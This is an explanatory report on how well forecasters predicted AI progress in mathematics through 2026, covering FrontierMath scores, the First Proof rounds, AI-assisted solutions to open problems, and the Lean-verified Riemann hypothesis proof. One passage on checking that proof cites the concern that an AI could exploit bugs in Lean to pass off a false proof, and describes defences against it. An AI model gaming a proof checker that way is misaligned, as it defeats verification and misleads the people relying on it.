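| June 2026, corrected problems | 87% | 88% |

The June 2026 scores are from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that every model scored higher on the corrected problems, so the last row exaggerates the progress since December. Most of the rise on Tier 4 was still real. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.5 was still scoring below 10% there in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in that tier, too few to explain the rise to 88%.

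### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 353 people forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

The pooled forecast was accurate partly by luck. The median of the forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3's score was about 30% below the final score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. These errors largely cancelled out when AI Digest pooled the forecasts.

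The early forecasters had only one score, which showed how good AI was at these problems but not how fast it was improving, so they had to judge from the difficulty of the problems or from the history of other benchmarks. The later forecasters had a second score, from which they could estimate an apparent rate of improvement. At that rate, more than 20 points every few weeks, AI would have solved the whole benchmark by the middle of 2025, but the best score rose by only about 16 points over the following year, or 22 points counting from Epoch AI's lower figure for o3. The jump at the end of 2024 came from a new kind of model, and two scores were too few to show whether such jumps would be common.

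The forecasters were fairly realistic about their uncertainty. Of the 132 who gave a valid range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, 76.5% gave one that did.

The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had made a worse forecast. In May 2025 he expected the score to end the year clearly above 50%, and he considered even 75% a reasonable forecast. He reasoned that models would soon solve most of the graduate-level problems, which together with the undergraduate ones make up three quarters of the benchmark. He later concluded that the tiers were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, partly because models can guess the answers to some hard ones, and that he had read too much into o3's sudden jump.

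He wrote this before Epoch AI found the errors, which suggest a third reason. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If no model could have earned a point on any of those, the highest possible score was 57%. The true maximum was probably somewhat higher, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty question. But 75% was probably impossible in 2025, however good the models were. In October 2025, Greg Burnham estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, as listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. At that point, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. His estimate may reflect the benchmark's errors as well as the models' limits.

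The errors also make the survey's median look less accurate. The same models score higher on the corrected problems, so the best model of 2025 would have scored above 40.7% without the errors. The forecasters were right about the score Epoch AI would publish, but they probably underestimated how good AI would be at the mathematics.

Other forecasts for 2025 were too high. A small Manifold market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, gave a 59% chance to a score of 50% or more. It gave only 12% to the range from 40% to 45%, where the score ended up, a surprise of about 3.1 bits. On Metaculus, 293 people forecast whether the score would pass 85%, and it did not. One argument against it listed in the question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, was that about 10% of the problems probably contained errors. Some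 problems did contain errors, but the true figure was four times as high.

### Forecasts for 2026

A year later forecasters had many more scores to extrapolate from, but they did worse on Tier 4. On February 23, 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave a 13% chance that the best score would reach 80% by the end of the year. On May 9 they still gave it only 16%, and their median forecast was between 60% and 70%. Five weeks later Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, a surprise of 2.6 bits.

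Epoch AI announced its review of the benchmark's errors two days after that May price. The traders had been watching scores on the faulty version, on which one trader reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Its successor, GPT-5.5, was available by late April and scores about 75% on the corrected Tier 4. So on the corrected problems, AI had already passed the score that traders expected for December. They had underestimated existing models because the benchmark's errors lowered the models' scores.

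The market's rules count an updated version of Tier 4 if it is about as difficult. They also exclude any system that uses more computing power than a human solver's wages would buy, so the official result could still be below 88%.

Traders were more confident about the easier tiers. On April 19, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave an 86% chance of a score of at least 80% on Tiers 1–3 by the end of the year. By mid-June, they gave it a 99% chance.

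Simple extrapolation also did well. In an Epoch AI podcast published in January 2026, a host said that if the trend continued, FrontierMath would probably be saturated by the end of the following year, with scores too close to the maximum to tell the best models apart. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in 2025, and only 23% of them predicted saturation by the end of 2030. Scores of 87% and 88% may not meet every definition of saturation, but they came four and a half years before that date.

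### First Proof

FrontierMath does not test proofs, which make up most research. For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) therefore took ten questions from their unpublished work and encrypted the solutions. Each question was a lemma, a minor theorem that helps to prove a larger one, with a known proof of at most five pages. The team published the questions on February 5, 2026 and the solutions about a week later. Anyone could enter, and the team did not grade the entries.

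Keeping the solutions off the web mostly worked. But in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reports that a sketch of one proof survived in an archived copy of a team member's website, and that a nearly identical version of another proof already existed. Models solved the problem with the nearly identical proof but could not complete the sketch of the other.

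In the team's own tests, public models solved two of the ten problems. Outsiders solved one more by having several models check one another's work. OpenAI and Google did better with models the public could not use. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) counts five proofs as probably correct. The company had at first been confident about six but withdrew one after experts examined it. Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six, although experts disagreed about one. Together the two companies at least partially solved as many as eight problems, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

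OpenAI's five solutions had some human help. Its staff suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some arguments after experts commented, and in some cases chose the best of several attempts. Google said nobody intervened in its system's work.

Daniel Litt told Howlett that he had expected "maybe two to three" clearly correct solutions from public models and that ten would have astonished him. His estimate for public models was right, but he gave it after the first results were out. After experts had examined the companies' proofs, he said the overall performance was higher than he had expected. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had used AI to solve an open problem, was "somewhat disappointed". A French mathematician said some of his colleagues were in shock. None of them had published a probability beforehand, so their reactions are hard to score.

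The organizers ran the next round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe ten new problems with known proofs of up to eight pages. They gave four systems 24 hours each, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses from academic teams, programs that call public models many times and check their work. Thirty specialists judged the proofs, labeled with random animal names, as they would for a journal. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only small repairs that any expert could make without a further check.

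Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. A third round followed in October, with a penalty for wrong answers and problems whose known proofs ran up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, a harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest known proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
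| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organizers | Organizers |
| Solved by OpenAI's model | about 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Solved by the best system | about 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Solved by at least one system | about 8 | 7 | 10 |

These figures probably understate the progress. OpenAI's February result came from an unreleased model with some human help, while the later ones came from public models working alone. The June problems were also chosen to be harder for AI. The organizers tested them on several leading models for up to 30 minutes each and kept ten that none of the models solved. Costs also fell. ProofCouncil spent about $3,200 on the June problems and $1,888 on the October ones, while OpenAI's model alone cost $117 and then $36.

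Progress was much slower for models that anyone can download. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists a harness built on one of these, Kimi K3, among the October round's entries. The harness cost about $2,000 to run, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers generally rated it below the leading model of December 2025. So a forecast about "AI" could have been right for one class of model and wrong for another in the same month.

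Contributors to the June round described in advance how hard their problems were. The time they had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Larry Guth of MIT had spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on his geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. But a problem about random processes had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a new method that impressed the referees.

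Richard Schwartz of Brown University came closer by predicting how an AI could solve his problem. He had already solved a famous question about paper Möbius bands, and his problem was a variant of it. He wrote that an AI would have to invent its own proof or recognize his old one and translate it into new terms, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his old proof. Several submitted solutions reused his terminology and even his labels without citing him.

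### Problems that nobody had solved

Every problem in FrontierMath and First Proof already had a human solution. When Epoch AI launched its set of unsolved problems in January 2026, it wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had. In the podcast from the same month, Litt discussed his prediction that AI might resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year. He meant conjectures that someone had stated in print and cared about, and preferably ones that somebody had spent at least a few hours on.

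The first solution in Epoch AI's set fits that description. It settled a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove without success. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Liam Price and Barreto, the student whom First Proof had disappointed. Brian had rated the problem "moderately interesting" in advance and thought a solution would be publishable in a specialist journal. On July 31, 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem from the set because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. Litt had warned in the podcast that people tend to call a problem easy once a model has solved it. Epoch AI may have been right about this one, but a forecaster would want to know beforehand whether a problem can be removed after it is solved.

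Credit was harder to assign in August. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A team of three people and Anthropic's Claude found one, and Epoch AI provisionally counted the problem as solved by AI. Another problem was to determine whether a particular group of symmetries, M23, can arise from the roots of a polynomial with rational coefficients. Epoch AI counted that one as solved by humans because the people who solved it said nobody could sharply separate their reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a third category for joint work and advised anyone who needs only two categories to count joint solutions as solved by AI.

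That advice could matter to bettors on Manifold, who on June 16 gave a 74% chance that AI would solve a problem from the set's "Solid Result" category during 2026. The market's creator plans to resolve it around January 1, 2027, and may have to decide how much human help a joint solution can include and still count.

For Epoch AI's newest set, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, selected 68 difficult open conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Solving any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, which avoids disputes over whether a proof is correct, and it gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours for each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures (3%).

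By October 29, 2026, however, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, which did not have to keep to the benchmark's budget. A forecast of a 3% score and a forecast that a quarter of the problems would be solved within about two months could therefore both have been right.

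## Did anyone foresee AI solving famous open problems?

Some forecasters expected AI to write first-rate research papers before 2030, and in August 2026 a well-known skeptic conceded a bet about it. Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Days before the proof came out, the central forecast on Metaculus for when one would appear was 2035.

### Litt's bet against AI research papers

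In March 2025 Daniel Litt posted a thread on social media mocking overblown predictions about AI. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher who had helped create FrontierMath, expected faster progress than Litt did and proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu bet $250 that by 2030 AI would be able to write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would pay $750 if he lost. Those odds suggest that Besiroglu thought the chance was above 25% and Litt thought it was below. Litt considered it quite likely that AI would help with such a paper by then, but he doubted that it could write one alone.

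Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, published the terms on Manifold so that other people could bet too. The best models of March 2030 would have to produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* in 2025, with no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt described that limit as a rough estimate of what a top mathematician's paper costs. He would judge the result, and meant to favor Besiroglu if it was unclear. He wanted models to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, but said that one autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would also do.

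Traders favored Besiroglu as well. The price on Besiroglu's market was 63% in October 2025, 56% by December, and 63% again in April 2026. If 63% was the right probability, his side of the bet was worth about $380 on average. One trader put the chance in single digits because he thought no model could write 25 pages of original derivations without a mistake. He allowed one possible exception, "a complete integration with Lean", which turned out to be a large one.

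Litt changed his mind long before the deadline. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him writing in February 2026 that he now expected to lose. He had been shortening his timelines gradually, but he had also come to think he had misjudged the models that already existed.

Litt conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months into a five-year bet, after OpenAI published solutions to several long-standing problems. He told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the bet's terms, but that he expected it to very soon. He said he had been wrong about the speed of progress. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. The models still lacked many human skills, he said, but could often make up for this with superhuman ones, such as the breadth of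 their knowledge.

### The open problems of 2026

The solutions that changed Litt's mind had begun to appear in the spring. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) that the model was general-purpose, with no special tuning for mathematics, and had no human input.

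| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, from 1946 | An OpenAI model disproved it |
| July 19 | Jacobian conjecture, from 1939 | Levent Alpöge disproved it with Claude |
| July 23 | Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, about 30 years old | Dmitry Rybin announced that it is false |
| July 30 | Maxwell conjecture, 153 years old | Philip Marathon announced that it is false |
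| August 1 | Ten problems stuck for at least a decade | An OpenAI model solved them or made substantial progress |
| August 23 | Whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | Alpöge showed with Claude that it does |
| September 8 | Navier–Stokes problem | An OpenAI model solved it |
| October 6 | 372 problems across mathematics | OpenAI released 722 manuscripts |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude proved it |
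| November 23 | VP versus VNP, from the late 1970s | Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs |

Alpöge, whose name appears three times in the table, is a number theorist at Anthropic. He found his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture during the World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Under the conjecture, any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be reversed by another polynomial map.

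The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, lists the two other July results. The four earliest results in the table each refuted a conjecture. Counterexamples are convenient targets for AI because each is a single object that people can often check by calculation. In late July, a cautious forecaster could still have believed that AI was good at finding counterexamples but far from proving a deep theorem.

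That became harder to believe on August 1, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which covers geometry, group theory, cryptography and several other fields. The company used an early internal version of its Astra model and spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not reveal how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution. Astra may not have been necessary for all ten. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two public models also proved one of the results, the existence of nonsofic groups. However, they did so after OpenAI's announcement, and knowing that a proof exists makes it easier to find one.

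In the same month, Anthropic reported that staff had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a related bound. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. This was a fair description of the result but a poor guide to what happened over the next three months.

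Later in August, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used Claude to show that the Euler equations for an idealized fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. Alpöge's result on the six-dimensional sphere followed a few days later in a paper of nearly 100 pages. A geometer quoted by Quanta Magazine called the paper "so poorly written" that it would be a burden to check.

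On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction, can also break down. Only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include this one, had been solved before then. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company says it took on the Millennium problems after hearing rumors about other people's progress. Such a rumor is useful even to someone who doesn't know the method, because it raises the chance that an attempt will succeed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on November 20.

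The dispute also changed how researchers claim credit. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed that people were using Lean proofs as time stamps, to claim a theorem before explaining it in writing.

### OpenAI's release of October 6

Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release. The papers cover 372 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of these problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to a ranking by AI models. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples.

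About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%, or 6% counting only full solutions. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. That is far below the $100,000 limit in Litt's bet, although many of the solutions would not be *Annals* papers.

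In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is a faster method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic operation in signal processing, but the speedup over the standard method is too small to matter on any real computer. He expected uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying mathematicians had not asked for the work, and many people online ridiculed the complaint.

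### The Riemann hypothesis in plain words

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, roughly one whole number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so near a million about one number in 14 is prime. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes there are below any number n. Below a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, an error of about 130.

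Mathematicians proved in 1896 that the error in estimating the number of primes up to n becomes negligible as a share of the count, but it could still have been very large in absolute terms. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is never much more than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the primes would then stay about as close to the estimate as if each number x were prime by chance, with probability 1/ln(x).

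Bernhard Riemann stated his conjecture in terms of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes. The function equals zero at infinitely many points in the complex plane. The zeros that matter have a real part, or horizontal coordinate, between 0 and 1. Each of them adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave from a zero with real part s grows like n^s. Riemann conjectured that these zeros all have real part exactly 1/2, so each wave would grow like the square root of n. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) notes that computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception. A single exception further out would still have made the hypothesis false.

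OpenAI's October release had included a weaker theorem, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. AI had proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the central line, so no wave grows faster than n^(7/8). For n = 10^24, the full hypothesis limits the error to roughly 10^12, while the weaker theorem limits it only to roughly 10^21. Aaronson thought the weaker theorem already had most of the consequences for number theory. A month and a half before the full proof, the release was also public evidence that AI could make progress on the problem.

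### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge described the work in a short letter, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. The letter's timeline runs from one of OpenAI's October 6 results to a proof on November 16, so the decisive work took about six weeks.

The proof is based on an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved the function field counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis long ago. Stepanov wanted to limit how many points of a certain kind could exist, so he built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every such point. For a given degree, more repeats give a tighter limit. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most 100 points.

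Repeated zeros depend on derivatives, since a polynomial's derivative is also zero wherever the polynomial has a double zero. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the argument was hard to transfer to them. Alpöge and Claude found that theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, could serve as a substitute. Each lift in a chain imitates one repetition of a zero.

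Alpöge chose the approach. He wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and he found the setting in which they might apply to the primes. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians.

The method also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. These functions control how evenly the primes are spread among the possible remainders when divided by a given number, for example how closely the number of primes ending in 3 matches the number ending in 7.

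Alpöge's part in the work matters when scoring forecasts about autonomous AI. Claude had failed in August with much less direction, but Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the November proof also used an unreleased model, so the difference could be due to the model, the mathematician or both. Litt had said that an *autonomous* proof of the hypothesis would win Besiroglu's bet. An expert chose the strategy for this one, and it came without a paper that a journal would print.

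### How others checked it

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Specialists would normally need months to judge a serious one. Alpöge released his proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines, and other people confirmed it within a day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks.

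1. The statement has to be the right one. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined, and Alpöge had not written it for the occasion.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a lookalike. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
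4. Every step has to be valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

The fourth check addresses an old worry about software errors. On the day of the announcement, Aaronson wrote that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit such a bug. Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. Aaronson also noted that people had retracted several AI results, none of which had a Lean proof.

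Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Any "sorry" would have added a fourth axiom, so this rules out hidden gaps.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It proves the same theorems and passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Alpöge had admitted that most of his code was probably unnecessary. He had also written in his letter that an English version would exceed 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was a joke and the true figure was about 60,000.

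Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it, so a forecast of when mathematicians would understand one could still be unresolved. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but relies on the Lean code for their proofs. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to rebuild the argument in their own terms.

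### What people had forecast

Metaculus has a long-running question about when someone will resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström and Mowshowitz both report that its central estimate was 2035 just before the announcement, and Mowshowitz adds that it was in the 2040s as recently as July. Forecasters had moved the estimate at least five years earlier in four months, but it was still about nine years too late.

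These dates make the crowd look somewhat slower than it was. Metaculus users do not have to update their forecasts, so the estimate includes some entered before the summer and autumn results. Mowshowitz thinks they really expected a date before 2035 but well after 2026.

A median date also does not show how much probability the crowd gave to the next few weeks. Suppose a forecaster assumes a constant daily chance of a proof, with even odds that one arrives within nine years. She then gives it about a 0.8% chance of arriving in the next 40 days, which corresponds to a surprisal of about 7 bits if it does. The crowd's actual distribution may have been different, but a 2035 median suggests a surprise of roughly this size.

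Claude did worse, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days in a screenshot posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford. That works out at 11 bits of surprise and, at a constant rate, would put the median date for a proof about 150 years away. Claude had also called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated, which would presumably include the imaginary forecaster's 0.8%. When it later reviewed its errors, it mostly blamed its failure to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought its confidence had been unjustified in any case.

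The most quoted individual forecast is Terence Tao's. Häggström writes that Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the Metaculus estimate. The forecast deserves less weight than its fame suggests, because Häggström links only to another person's post on X. That leaves it unclear whether Tao meant a median, a cautious guess or a date for a human proof.

Häggström, a mathematician, considers the proof a huge surprise to most people, including those who had followed the year's earlier results. He recalls that in September 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by raising the prospect of AI solving the hypothesis. Marcus was objecting to a stated ambition and gave no date that could be checked.

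The people who expected a proof sooner also made few forecasts that anyone can score. The night before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether AI would need several more years, and he replied that nobody could be sure anymore. A regular reader of his blog wrote on the day of the announcement that he had predicted an early proof "again and again". He had bet another reader a penny on whether it would come by the end of 2027, but that stake is too small to show how confident either was.

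Forecasts about famous problems in general were better than forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis. In October 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave an 18% chance that AI would solve a conjecture from Wikipedia's list before 2027. By April 2026, before any of the results in the table above, the probability had risen to 29%. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, so if its proof counts as AI's work, the surprisal was 2.5 bits at the October probability and 1.8 bits at the April one. The market had only 24 traders in April, and its question was much easier to get right because solving any of 129 problems would count. Someone could reasonably have expected AI to solve a famous conjecture in 2026 and still have been astonished by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

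### The P versus NP market

With the Riemann hypothesis proved, Aaronson called P versus NP the greatest problem left. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but nobody knows a fast method guaranteed to solve very large ones. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, which would mean that P and NP are different.

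In September, after the Navier–Stokes result, a commenter on Computational Complexity challenged the blog's recent statement that nobody should expect a solution soon. Bettors mostly shared the blog's view until late November. Then the price of a Kalshi contract on a resolution before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50% in roughly a week, according to a post by the writer Patrick McKenzie, quoted by Mowshowitz.

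The Riemann proof probably started the rise, and two further results made P versus NP look closer. On November 23, Anthropic published a proof that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI published another a few hours later. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and concerns whether some easily defined polynomials need an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. Herbst describes it as a warm-up for the larger problem. The next evening, OpenAI announced that it had settled a question from the late 1960s about how fast a computer can in principle multiply two large grids of numbers.

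None of these results settles P versus NP. A move from 5% to 50% raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, so a trader who made it on this evidence was treating the week's news as 19 times as likely if a resolution was coming before 2028 as if it wasn't. That is a lot to infer from success on related problems, though part of the move may have corrected a price that was already too low.

Mowshowitz thought that the price should have been above 5% before the news and that the jump was an overreaction, though he had no strong opinion about the right price for 2028. He was more critical of how the prices for different deadlines fitted together. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified solution before 2027, which was 37 days away. At that rate, the chance by the end of 2027 would be about 85%, so a price just above 50% made sense only if traders expected progress to slow sharply after New Year. Mowshowitz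 considered the 16% too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low.

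## Did machine-checked proof also arrive earlier than forecast?

In 2026 AI produced machine-checked versions of two enormous proofs, those of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Both came earlier than small prediction markets had suggested, though one mathematician had said in 2024 that AI might soon do this for the classification. AI has also begun to prove properties of software on a large scale, but there are few dated forecasts to compare that with.

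Formal proof is the mathematical skill closest to what safety verification needs. In autoformalization, a machine translates a proof written for people into a language such as Lean and fills in every skipped step. The machine doesn't have to discover the proof, so forecasts about autoformalization differ from forecasts about solving open problems.

### Marcus, Szegedy and the early markets

Past projects suggested a long wait. Microsoft Research's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* reports that Georges Gonthier and his colleagues spent more than six years on a formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem. That theorem is only the first major step in the classification of finite simple groups.

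In 2022 Gary Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can verify. A Manifold market based on this prediction, *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, will resolve to "Yes" if an AI can convert at least 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post on the arXiv preprint server in 2029. In 2025 or earlier, traders gave this an 83% chance.

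Marcus's prediction is still open. Success with two famous theorems does not show that AI can handle an arbitrary proof. Most of the results in OpenAI's October release also came without complete Lean proofs, but this doesn't show that AI failed to produce them, since OpenAI may not have tried equally hard on every result.

Marcus used the same task again in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The bet covers the list as a whole, so it doesn't show what probability either man gave to the item on proofs.

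Christian Szegedy, who worked on AlphaProof and is now at Math, Inc., has long promoted autoformalization. In Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, in a passage reposted by the forum user nymnympseudonym, he predicted that "the problem-solving aspect of mathematics will basically vanish". This bold forecast is about mathematics in general and includes no date by which machines could translate the existing literature, so it can't be scored here.

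At least one early market correctly gave low odds that AI would be able to convert recent mathematical results into formal proofs by 2025. Accrue's *Jesper Cockx*, a page that tracks the market's creator, lists it as resolved with a final price of 5%, which suggests that the answer was "No".

### Buzzard's schedule for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved it in the 1990s. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard began a five-year project, funded with £1 million from a British research council, to put a modern version of the proof into Lean. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* gives September 2029 as the end of the funding.

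Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem to results mathematicians already knew in the 1980s, and to leave those results unproved in Lean. The whole proof runs to 2,000–3,000 pages when written out in full, and when he applied in 2023, a typical formalization project covered a few hundred pages at most.

In his April 8 talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) was still confident of reaching that goal by 2029, but he could not see a path to formalizing all of Fermat by then. He added that AI optimists would say it would all be done within a year. Claude finished the full formalization a little over four months after the talk.

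Buzzard knew how fast autoformalization was improving. In March, researchers at Meta had used AI agents to formalize a 700-page textbook in a week, for about $100,000. At that pace, 3,000 pages would take about a month. He joked that he could spend his grant on a cruise, come back in 2028 and have the available tools do everything in a week.

Buzzard did not believe it because companies had picked theorems whose definitions were either in Mathlib already or easy to write. Fermat's Last Theorem needs many complicated definitions that Mathlib lacked, and a good definition can take far more thought than its length suggests. Mathlib's contributors had spent months on the definition of a Riemannian manifold, a kind of curved space. When Buzzard asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, which his own project needed, the first attempt was wrong, the second was less wrong and the third was nearly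 right. He thought it would have been easier to write the definition himself.

People who built these systems described the same limit. A researcher at Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas of mathematics, so the company couldn't yet formalize proofs in them.

Buzzard ended with two challenges. One was to define a family of geometric objects that every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses. The other was to formalize Mazur's theorem, whose proof fills a 150-page paper from 1977.

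### Fermat in 11 days

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Published | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Working time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Length of the human proof | 2,000–3,000 pages | about 15,000 pages |
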